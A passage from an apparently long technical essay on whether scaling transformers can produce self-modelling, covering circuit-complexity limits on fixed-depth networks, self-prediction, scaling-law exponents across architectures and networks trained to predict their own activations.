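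Forecasters should state how much more compute their predictions cover. Going from 3 to 70 billion parameters takes about 23 times the compute with the same data, and over 500 times if the data grow in proportion. At best, Snell and colleagues' method predicted results at about four times the compute of the models it used. Only developers could make such a forecast for frontier models, because outsiders don't know the models' sizes or what else changed between releases.

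## Whether more parameters can carry a fixed architecture across a representational threshold

Any forecast from smaller models assumes that a larger model of the same design can represent what self-modelling needs, which is the fourth premise of the argument for scale. A representational threshold is a size below which no network in a family can represent what a task requires, and above which some network can. Scaling can take a model past such a threshold only if it increases the right dimension, and for some tasks no size may be large enough.

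### Width, depth and universal approximation

Developers can spend parameters on width or on depth. By the formula 12 × width² × depth, these three networks all have about 1.2 billion parameters:

| Width | Depth |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6 layers |
| 2,048 | 24 layers |
| 1,024 | 96 layers |

Width sets how much a network can process at once, and depth sets how many steps it can take in sequence. In real model families, depth grows more slowly than parameter count. The largest Pythia model has almost 600 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only six times as many layers.

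In their classic form, universal approximation theorems state that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, provided it is wide enough. This does not make depth unnecessary, because the theorems fix the number of inputs and put no limit on width, and the width required can grow exponentially as inputs get longer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore stresses that a proof that transformers can do something is informative only if it limits their width. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

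### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose a network reads a list of 1,024 permutations of five objects, such as "swap the first two", and has to give the final order. The sequence of permutations matters, so the network can't just count how often each one occurs. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the same swaps in reverse order give CABDE.

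Applying the permutations in turn takes 1,024 steps. A faster method combines neighbours in pairs, which leaves 512 permutations, and repeats this until one is left, after ten rounds. Doubling the length of the list adds one round. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every pair of permutations.

Width can replace some of this depth, but only with much larger tables. A table that combines four permutations at once cuts the ten rounds to five but needs 120⁴ entries, about 207 million. A table that handles a list of only ten permutations in a single step would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

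Some related problems have much better shortcuts. If every move rotates the five objects by some number of places, the network can add up the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by five, and the order of the moves doesn't matter. Such shortcuts exist whenever the permutations form a solvable group, which is one that breaks down into simple parts of this kind, but the group of all permutations of five objects is not solvable.

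### What a network of fixed depth can compute

Researchers study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits made of logic gates. *LED* (2026) sets out the standard definitions, in which n is the length of the input:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether more than half the inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs.
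- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows in proportion to log n. They use AND, OR and NOT gates that take at most two inputs each.

In both cases the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The method of combining pairs shows that composing permutations of five objects is in NC1, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is among the hardest problems in that class. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 would equal NC1.

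*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers of fixed depth are within TC0 if they have logarithmic precision. Under this assumption, the number of bits in each activation grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Numbering the positions in an input of a million tokens, for example, takes about 20 bits. A transformer layer processes every position at the same time, mostly by adding and multiplying, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. A fixed number of layers therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth.

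Extra width does not remove the limit, even if it grows polynomially with the length of the input. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers, some lists of permutations are too long for the network to compose.

Extra depth can carry a transformer across such a threshold. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass. Tracking five objects through a list of permutations is one example. The same depth is enough to tell whether a path connects two points in a network.

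Combining permutations in pairs takes few layers for texts of realistic length. If each round takes two layers, the 6-layer network in the table above could compose 8 permutations this way, the 24-layer network 4,096, and the 96-layer network about 280 trillion, far more than any prompt contains. All three have the same number of parameters. Scaling up can therefore carry a family of models across this threshold for any practical length, as long as some of the added parameters go into extra layers.

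### Writing out intermediate steps

A model can also write down the order of the objects after each permutation in the list. Each new token then depends only on the last recorded order and the next permutation, so a shallow network can compute it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that transformers can recognise every regular language with a number of written steps proportional to the input length. According to the summary of the result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

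*LED* cites a proof that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if it writes a number of steps proportional to log n, although the same number of layers would take it further. This is because a layer updates every position at once, while a written step adds a single token. In the example above, the first round of combining produces 512 results, too many to fit in ten tokens. Looped models run the same layers several times, which adds depth in a similar way to adding layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that, for a logarithmic number of repetitions, looped models can do strictly more than written steps can.

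### Which results rest on an unproved assumption

| Result | Assumes TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision stay within TC0 | No |
| Depth proportional to log n is enough to compose the permutations | No |
| Written steps proportional to n are enough | No |
| Fixed depth with constant precision is not enough | No |
| Fixed depth with logarithmic precision is not enough | Yes |

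The result for constant precision is unconditional because constant-precision transformers fall in a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits can't solve parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. Parity is a special case of composing permutations. If every permutation in a list is either "swap the first two" or "do nothing", the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd.

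Logarithmic precision may be a fairer idealisation of real networks than constant precision, even though real networks store their activations in a fixed number of bits. The constant-precision result describes inputs that grow without limit while the precision stays the same, but 16 or 32 bits may be plenty for the input lengths that models actually read.

Whether TC0 equals NC1 is still open. Two papers from November 2026, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, explicitly assume that they differ. A proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared the same month, but it concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of operating on bits. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't supply a technique for separating the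 traditional classes.

Fortnow remains pessimistic about the best-known question of this kind, whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he points out that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible set of neural-network weights, along with every other efficient algorithm. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels that such a proof is "not far", given how quickly AI has been proving other lower bounds. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, because both lie inside P, but Aaronson is optimistic about lower bounds in general.

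If TC0 equalled NC1, constant-depth circuits could compose the permutations. The argument against fixed-depth transformers would then fail, but they still might not be able to compose the permutations, because the theorem shows only that everything they can compute is in TC0.

### Predicting the outcome of one's own reasoning

These theorems directly limit one form of self-modelling. Suppose a model correctly composes 1,000 permutations by writing down each intermediate order. Someone then gives it a new list and asks it to predict, without written working, the order it would reach. The correct prediction is the composed permutation, so the model has to solve the problem without the intermediate steps. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can both solve lists of every length with written steps and predict all its answers in a single pass.

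It can't even be right most of the time as the lists get longer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a method of disguising lists that leads to this conclusion. Let g₁, …, gₙ be permutations to compose, and choose random permutations h₀, …, hₙ. Then

(h₀⁻¹g₁h₁)(h₁⁻¹g₂h₂)…(hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ) = h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ

because each h cancels with its inverse next to it. The disguised list looks random, and anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer from the disguised one. Suppose a network is right on 60% of random lists. A circuit can give it many disguised versions of one list in parallel, undo the disguises and take the most common answer, which will almost always be right. All this fits within constant depth, so a network that kept scoring 60% on ever longer lists would give a TC0 circuit that is always right. (The argument needs a slightly stronger conjecture, because it shows only that a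 suitable circuit exists for each length, without a general rule for building them.)

A deeper model can make such predictions for longer lists, but it can also write out solutions to harder problems, some of which probably have no shortcut like combining pairs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers problems that a shallow transformer can solve by writing out the steps, but that would otherwise require layers in proportion to the number of steps. Predicting the result of 10,000 such steps could require thousands of layers. No developer is likely to build a network that deep, so this threshold is out of reach in practice for long chains of reasoning.

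The limit applies equally to an outside model of the same depth that reads the same prompt, so it is not evidence about privileged access. The limit also allows partial success. GPT-5.2 partly predicted its decisions on ethical dilemmas, and it may have needed only the gist of each dilemma to do so, because its decisions may not have depended on every step of its reasoning.

### Whether a network can contain a model of itself

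A more sweeping argument is that full self-modelling is impossible at any size. A network that contained a complete model of itself would have to contain a model of that model, and so on without end. It would also need more storage than it has. A network with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores 160 billion bits. If nothing in those parameters is redundant, an exact description of them takes all 160 billion bits, leaving none for reading the description or doing any other work. A larger network has the same problem, because the description grows in proportion to the storage.

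The argument about room holds for an exact second copy of parameters that can't be compressed. The argument from endless nesting is weaker, because a program can print its own complete source code by using one piece of text both as instructions and as data. A complete self-description is therefore logically possible, but it must be shorter than the thing it describes.

A useful self-model can be far smaller than a full copy of the network. If a model stored its success rate in each of 1,000 subjects as a 16-bit number, the list would take up 16,000 bits, one ten-millionth of the network above. The list would contain almost no information about how the network works, but the model could use it to warn people that it is weak on, say, maritime law. A larger network has room for a more detailed summary. However, Variengien's results suggest that current models lack information about their own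 performance, rather than room to store it.

A network can also model itself by self-simulation, as Binder and colleagues proposed. It computes its answer internally and then examines it. This needs no extra storage for a self-description and stays accurate when the network changes, but it takes extra steps.

One kind of self-prediction fails at any model size. If a model must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer is false. The question causes this failure by making the prediction the same as the behaviour it predicts, so the problem doesn't arise when the two are separate.

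### The second letter of an answer

Suppose someone asks a model, "If I asked you for the capital of Australia, what would the second letter of your answer be?" The model must reply with one letter, without writing out any reasoning. If it would wrongly answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital directly, the correct self-prediction is Y. An answer based only on the facts would be A, from "Canberra".

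To get this right by self-simulation, the network must first arrive at "Sydney" internally, then retrieve its spelling, then pick out the second letter. It has to retrieve the spelling because a model that handles a whole word as one token doesn't receive the individual letters as input. Suppose the network has 24 layers, its activations represent "Sydney" after layer 18, and extracting the letter takes four more layers. The letter is ready after layer 22, in time for the output. If the activations don't represent "Sydney" until after layer 22, only two layers remain and the model fails, even though it would have answered "Sydney" if asked directly.

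Adding layers after that point or having the model write "Sydney" first would solve the problem. Once the word is written, the network processes it from the bottom layer up and can use all 24 layers to find the letter. But anyone who reads the word can also find its second letter, so although written steps extend what a model can work out about itself, the result no longer meets Lindsey's criterion of internality.

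Extra width might let the network learn a shortcut straight from the question to the letter Y. The prediction would be right, but it wouldn't be based on the model's answer. If developers later taught the model that the capital is Canberra, its answer would change while its prediction might stay at Y. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the predictions did change when the models' answers changed, which is some evidence that the models computed the answer rather than relying on a shortcut.

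If a network always forms its answer three-quarters of the way through its layers, a 24-layer network has 6 layers left for further work on that answer, and a 96-layer network has 24. But a deeper network may use its extra layers to refine the answer until the end, which leaves none for further work. Pretraining rewards better next-token prediction, so it rewards forming the answer early only where the text calls for further work on it. Human writing rarely includes questions about a model's own hypothetical answers, so training on such questions may matter more than adding layers.

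The example also suggests why Binder and colleagues' models could not predict features of a story. To find the second letter of the hundredth word by self-simulation, a model would have to choose the first 99 words internally, and each word normally takes a full pass through the network.

### Which states later layers and later tokens can read

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a list of numbers at each position. Later layers can use the earlier results at that position unless something has overwritten them. Attention also lets a layer use results from other positions, but only those computed by lower layers. When layer 31 processes a word, it can use what the network had computed by the end of layer 30 for every earlier word.

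If a 40-layer network forms an internal state in layer 30 while reading the word "Australia", only layers 31 to 40 can use that state at later words. If turning the state into a report takes 15 more layers, the network can't do it, whether the question comes five words later or five thousand. Additional text lets the network do more work in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of sequential steps available between the state and the report.

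A result can return to the lower layers only through a token that the model writes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 260,000 holds at most about 18 bits, while the activations behind it might consist of 5,376 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 86,000 bits. A model can convey more by writing many tokens, but it has to put the state into words before the lower layers can use it.

A network of this kind therefore cannot report on all of its own processing in a single pass, because the layers that produce the report come after the states it describes. If a report takes four layers, it cannot cover the results of the last four, which make up about 17% of a 24-layer network but about 4% of a 96-layer one. A deeper model could thus have access to a larger share of its processing.

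The self-reports researchers have tested so far need much less than this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' models detected an injection after it had ended, which only requires later positions to read stored activations from earlier ones. Even untrained networks carry a trace of where a disturbance was, and the smallest Llama, with 16 layers, learned to report the location, so the fourth premise holds for that task.

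### What training finds

A network may be able to represent a solution that training almost never reaches. One example is parity, which is in TC0 and could matter for a model's knowledge of its own situation. Suppose a user says "switch" whenever a chatbot should start or stop playing a character. After many switches, the chatbot should be in character only if the number of switches is odd.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes Hahn and Rofin's (2024) theory of why such tasks are hard to learn. A task's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity on 101 bits it is 101, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. For majority on 101 bits it is only about 8, because a single flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin show that a transformer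 whose output is highly sensitive to its input is also highly sensitive to its parameters. Small changes to parameters that solve a high-sensitivity task therefore make the network do much worse, so training is unlikely to find those parameters. A larger network does not change the task's sensitivity. But if the chatbot writes down whether it is in character after every switch, each step depends only on the last note and the latest command.

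Models can also learn methods that work only for the lengths they were trained on. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites experiments in which transformers learned shortcuts that failed on longer inputs. A model that keeps track of its role through 20 switches may therefore lose track after 200, and a test of short conversations would not show this.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* found in experiments that the depth transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the depth that theory requires. Depth is therefore plausibly a practical limit as well as a theoretical one, at least for tasks that consist of tracking a state.

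Other architectures can have different limits, but carrying a compact memory from one token to the next isn't enough to escape the transformer's. State-space models such as Mamba do this and still fall within TC0. By contrast, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that one version of the gated DeltaNet, which also carries a memory, can track any finite-state system, even at fixed precision. If TC0 ≠ NC1, this architecture can do at fixed depth what no fixed-depth transformer can do, however wide. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* had predicted that any massively scaled model would probably share the transformer's restrictions, because training at that scale depends on doing most of the work in parallel.

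These theorems apply to self-modelling only where a self-report requires a computation they cover, such as composing permutations. To test whether depth limits self-prediction in practice, researchers could train the three 1.2-billion-parameter networks on the same data, with several seeds each, and then train them further on questions like the one about the second letter. The questions would have to be ones that all three networks can answer directly, so that any difference comes from the extra steps. If the 6-layer network still failed after extensive training while the 24- and 96-layer networks succeeded, depth would be the likely obstacle, although the failure would not prove that no suitable parameters exist.

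## What scaling laws say about changing the architecture

An architecture that can compute things a transformer can't is only useful if developers can afford to train it. They therefore compare designs by how much compute each one needs to reach a given loss. Some designs save the same fraction of compute at every scale. Others might save more as models grow, so that with enough compute they achieve results the old design could never reach in practice. Which kind of saving a new design offers depends on how the exponent of its scaling law compares with that of the old design.

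### Equal and unequal exponents

Let x be the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor that even an ideal predictor would have. If developers divide each training budget well between parameters and data, x roughly follows a power law in the compute C:

x = K/C^g

K is the coefficient and g the exponent. Solving for compute gives C = (K/x)^(1/g). The compute-equivalent gain of a new design is the compute the old one needs divided by the compute the new one needs, at the same excess loss:

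C_old/C_new = (K_old/x)^(1/g_old) ÷ (K_new/x)^(1/g_new)

If the exponents are equal, x cancels and the gain is (K_old/K_new)^(1/g) at every scale. Because g is small, a small reduction in the coefficient saves a lot of compute. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the coefficient by 11% halves the compute needed to reach any target loss.

If the exponents differ, the gain is proportional to 1/x^(1/g_old − 1/g_new). When the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows as the target loss approaches the floor, as long as both laws hold.

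For example, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs. The LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Their fits gave K = 39.7 and g = 0.067 for the LSTM, and K = 86.2 and g = 0.093 for the transformer, with C measured in arithmetic operations.

| Excess loss | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
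| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 440 |

Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute for the transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by 18. The constants are rounded; Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 for the first two rows. The third row lies well beyond their experiments.

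### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents of today's language models come from general mechanisms that most design changes leave alone. They write the loss as

L = c_t/t^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_d/d + L₀

where t is training time (the sum of the step sizes over all training steps), w is width, d is depth and L₀ is the floor. On their account, architecture and data affect the coefficients c_t, c_w and c_d, but not the powers.

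The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network has to raise that token's score far above the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, using a one-layer network that learns to match the predictions of another. When the correct predictions are close to certain, the excess loss falls as 1/s, where s is the spread of the learning network's scores. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two scores are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

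The slope of the loss, which drives learning, then shrinks as 1/s². The spread s therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², so s³ grows in proportion to training time t. The excess loss falls as 1/t^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much training. This derivation does not depend on which patterns the text contains, but it does require that the correct predictions are peaked and that the learner is still far from matching them. When the correct predictions were nearly flat, the loss fell much faster, roughly exponentially.

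The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and interfere. In a space with w dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/w, so doubling the width halves the interference.

The depth term comes from averaging. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers of a language model make similar, small corrections. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over twice as many layers halves the squared error. Liu and Gore's measurements favour this explanation over one in which the layers follow a smooth process in ever finer steps, which would make the term fall as 1/d³.

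A deeper network may not have more steps available for modelling itself. Extra layers that average out errors lower the loss without carrying out a longer chain of steps. A deeper transformer could therefore predict text better without getting better at simulating its own answers.

Liu and Gore combine the terms by choosing the best shape for each network and the best split of compute between size and data. The excess loss then falls as 1/C^(1/6), where C is compute. Limited training accounts for half of this loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. Halving the depth coefficient would halve the compute needed for any target loss, halving the width coefficient would cut it by a factor of 4, and halving the time coefficient would cut it by a factor of 8. These factors are the same for small and large models.

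The formula fits existing models fairly well. It predicts exponents of 1/3 for training time and 1 for both width and depth. Fits to four Pythia models with a free training-time exponent gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. On 235 of the Chinchilla runs, where the amount of data takes the place of training time, the free exponents were 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. The width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction, and the depth exponent is too uncertain to be a strong test. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is weaker still, because Liu and Gore estimated three constants from only six models.

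All of these models are ordinary transformers, so the fits don't show whether other designs have similar exponents. Liu and Gore predict that looped transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, will have the same exponents with different coefficients. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment that may contradict this. A mixture-of-experts model that ran its middle layers twice improved faster with compute than an unlooped model with nearly the same parameter count and compute per token. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so looping may not be the reason.

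### The LSTM and the transformer

The LSTM comparison is more direct evidence that changing the architecture can change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text and tuned the step size separately for each architecture.

They also tested what later improvements to the transformer had contributed. In one series of models, they undid four changes made since 2017 to the activation function, normalization, the encoding of word positions and the schedule for step sizes. This moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. The gap in exponent between the transformer and the LSTM is more than six times as large. Replacing the optimizer, the method that adjusts the parameters, also made little difference to the exponent. So most recent improvements seem to save a constant factor, as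 Liu and Gore would expect, while replacing the LSTM with the transformer brought a saving that grew with scale.

These networks were very small and predicted text badly. The gains were 7.9 and 29 at losses of 5.3 and 4.4, which include the floor of 1.9. A model with a loss of 4.4 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 81 equally likely tokens. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about eight times as many operations to reach 4.4, so even the figure of 29 appears to rest on some extrapolation.

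Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate much further, to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, over 60,000 times the compute of their largest run. At that budget, they estimate that all the innovations they considered together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, changes this estimate to 485 or 35,860. The existence of a gain is therefore much more certain than its size.

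The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Every LSTM had a single layer, because two layers did worse, while the transformers got deeper as they got wider. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent.

An exponent can also be uncertain when the curve fits well. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the learning curve of one image model almost equally well, provided the coefficient and the floor could change too. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for larger amounts of data. Halving the excess error would take 18 times the data with an exponent of 0.24 and under 6 times with 0.40. Gundlach and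 colleagues removed some of this freedom by using the same floor for every design, and other plausible floors changed their exponents relatively little.

The two accounts may both be right, because they cover different conditions. Liu and Gore's formula describes large, well-trained models. When they fitted the width and depth terms, they left out the two smallest Pythia models, which are bigger than anything Gundlach and colleagues trained. The small transformers' exponent of 0.093 is well below the predicted 1/6 (0.167), while Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 is close to it. Liu and Gore also allow for other classes of designs with their own exponents, and the LSTM could belong to one. Training much larger LSTMs would help decide between these possibilities, but few developers have a reason to pay for that.

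An advantage can also grow with scale when the architecture stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers to put most of a growing budget into parameters instead of data, and the Chinchilla result later provided a better split. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the better split gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets and that this gain increases as budgets grow. Researchers can therefore credit a growing gain to a new architecture only if they give both designs the best split.

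### Building a symmetry into the network

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a clearer change in exponents in chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, they trained networks on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating the molecule should rotate the forces with it and leave the energy unchanged. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network's architecture guarantees it.

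They compared an unconstrained network with three designs that build in the symmetry, in increasingly elaborate ways.

| How the network handles rotation | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rule | 0.142 | 130 times |
| Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| More complex geometric quantities | 0.403 | 6 times |

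The designs also differ in other ways, so the table alone does not show that symmetry caused the rise in the exponent. But the last design's exponent also rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it use more detailed geometric quantities.

They then tried to teach the rule to the unconstrained network by adding a second term to its loss, which rewarded correct predictions for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. In this case, rewarding the property during training did not substitute for building it into the architecture. The network learned more from each example, but each example took six times as much compute, and the exponent for compute did not change.

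The symmetry results are only weak evidence that developers must also build self-modelling into a network, because rotation is an exact rule that engineers can write down, and nobody has a comparable rule for self-knowledge. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested only one kind of symmetry term, on networks small enough for a single graphics processor. On a different task, Brehmer and colleagues (2025) found that unconstrained networks gained more from added parameters than equivariant ones did. Training has also taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama at least one narrow self-modelling skill, locating injected concepts, without any change to its architecture.

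### Rankings that change with scale

When two architectures have different scaling exponents, the one that does better in a small experiment can do worse at larger scale. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer are extended to less compute, they cross at roughly 10^13 operations, and below that point the LSTM would be ahead.

Designs closer to the transformer can also change rank as they grow. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures trained on the same text for the same number of steps, with model sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used more compute per pass.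 The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, improved only from 2.23 to 2.16 when it grew from 224 to 739 million parameters, while the standard transformer improved from 1.75 to 1.61.

The standard transformer improved most steeply with compute of the ten designs, but others beat it at particular sizes, so a comparison at one size can mislead. These slopes are not exponents in the sense used above, because Tay and colleagues did not subtract a floor or choose the best amount of training for each size.

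In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose testing each new architecture at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and fitting a separate scaling law to it. They did this for two designs that mix full attention with layers that need less compute. The laws predicted the losses of larger runs, with up to about ten times the compute, to within 0.5%. They were less accurate when the training recipe changed. For a model trained on about 13 times as many tokens per parameter as the longest comparable run, the law's loss predictions were all too high, by about 1% on average.

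A scaling law therefore predicts the performance of larger models well only when they share the design it was fitted to. Coefficients differ even among transformers. Liu and Gore's fits give a depth coefficient of 7.3 for Pythia and 3.0 for Chinchilla, though differences in data may explain part of the gap. A network with feedback connections, or with a component that monitors the rest, would need its own experiments at several sizes. Existing laws give no reason to expect such a network to fail, or to expect that it would model itself better if it learned to predict text with less compute.

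### Whether average loss reflects self-knowledge

Even a perfect scaling law for the new design would arguably miss changes in self-knowledge, because it would predict only the average loss. Very few tokens in a text depend on what the model knows about itself, so a new architecture could greatly improve self-knowledge and hardly change that loss.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the model's self-knowledge, and a new design lowers the loss on those tokens by 1, which makes the right token 2.7 times as likely. The average loss then falls by 0.0001. By the original Chinchilla formula, a 10-billion-parameter model could get the same reduction from about 20 million (0.2%) more parameters. The ArchSpace predictions for larger runs were off by about 0.008 on average, some 80 times the size of this effect. A developer comparing architectures by loss would probably not notice the improvement.

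Rotation is different because it matters to every force prediction, so building it into a network lowers almost all of the network's errors at once. A new design is most likely to change a scaling law by a large amount when it helps with most of the network's predictions.

None of these scaling studies measured self-knowledge, so they test the argument only indirectly. The best indirect evidence is that architectures with the same loss can have very different abilities. Three of the models that Tay and colleagues trained had a loss of 1.61. After identical further training, they scored as follows on two collections of language-understanding tasks (GLUE and SuperGLUE) and a test of answering questions about a passage (SQuAD):

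| Model | Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.7 billion | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens its representation of the input from layer to layer, and the MLP-Mixer processes the input without attention. Both could match the standard transformer's loss, but they were worse at tasks that require relating one part of a text to another. This conflicts with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss predicts ability across architectures when the data stay the same. The designs Tay and colleagues tested may have been more unusual.

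The two ArchSpace designs are a more recent example. Their losses after pretraining differed by 2% (2.49 and 2.54). After the same additional training on long texts, they scored 57.0 and 36.1 on a test that requires finding information in inputs of about 64,000 tokens. Like self-knowledge, the ability to use such distant information probably helps predict few tokens. But Wang and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the better model, which also used more compute, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

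The argument fails for one basic form of self-knowledge, calibration, because the loss directly rewards it. Suppose a model is choosing between two possible next words, and the one it rates more likely is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is 1.39 if it gives that word a probability of 99%, but only 0.61 if it gives it 70%. Overconfidence about the next token therefore raises the loss considerably, and it affects a large share of tokens. This may partly explain why Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models.

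Within one architecture family, a forecast of loss may help predict how well larger models will judge their own answers, but that relationship may not hold if the architecture changes.

The argument is therefore most convincing for abilities that are rarely needed to predict ordinary text, such as reporting a change in one's own activations or predicting one's own answer to a hypothetical question. Researchers could test it by training two architectures on the same data until their losses matched, with several seeds each, and giving both the same post-training. They would compare how well the models locate disturbances in their activations, and how much better each model predicts its own answers than another equally capable model predicts them. If one architecture did better by more than the variation between seeds, there would be a real difference in self-modelling that average loss did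 not reflect. The researchers should also measure loss separately on questions about the model itself, since an improvement too small to see in the average could be large there.

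## Networks designed to model themselves

Developers built the architectures in those scaling studies to predict text or molecular forces. A network could instead include a part designed to represent the network itself. The case for building such a part rests on two limits of ordinary language models that adding parameters does not remove. Their pretraining text has no record of their own computations, and their upper layers cannot feed results directly back to the lower ones.

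A network can instead be designed to predict its own activations. Its actual activations then provide a correct answer for every input, and these answers stay up to date as the network learns. Feedback connections can carry the predictions to the layers that could use them. On this view, a large transformer may pick up fragments of self-knowledge, but only a network with both self-prediction and feedback connections would acquire it reliably.

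### Predicting one's own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, colour photographs and film reviews. The self-modelling versions had extra outputs that had to match the activations in chosen layers of the same network. Their loss was

loss = w_c × classification error + w_s × average squared error of the predicted activations

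where w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

The researchers then measured the networks' complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the parameters in the final layer. The second, the real log canonical threshold, roughly estimates how many parameters a solution effectively uses. They removed the extra outputs before measuring, so the networks they compared had the same structure. Over ten runs of each version, self-modelling lowered both measures on all three tasks. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews.

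Premakumar and colleagues attribute the simplification to training, which can adjust the activations as well as the predictions, so a network can make itself easier to predict. This need not involve much self-knowledge. For example, a unit that always has the value 3 is perfectly predictable but carries no information. The digit networks had an even easier solution, because their output layer read the same hidden layer it had to predict and could copy it. A network could copy that layer perfectly without representing that it was unsure whether a digit was a 4 or a 9.

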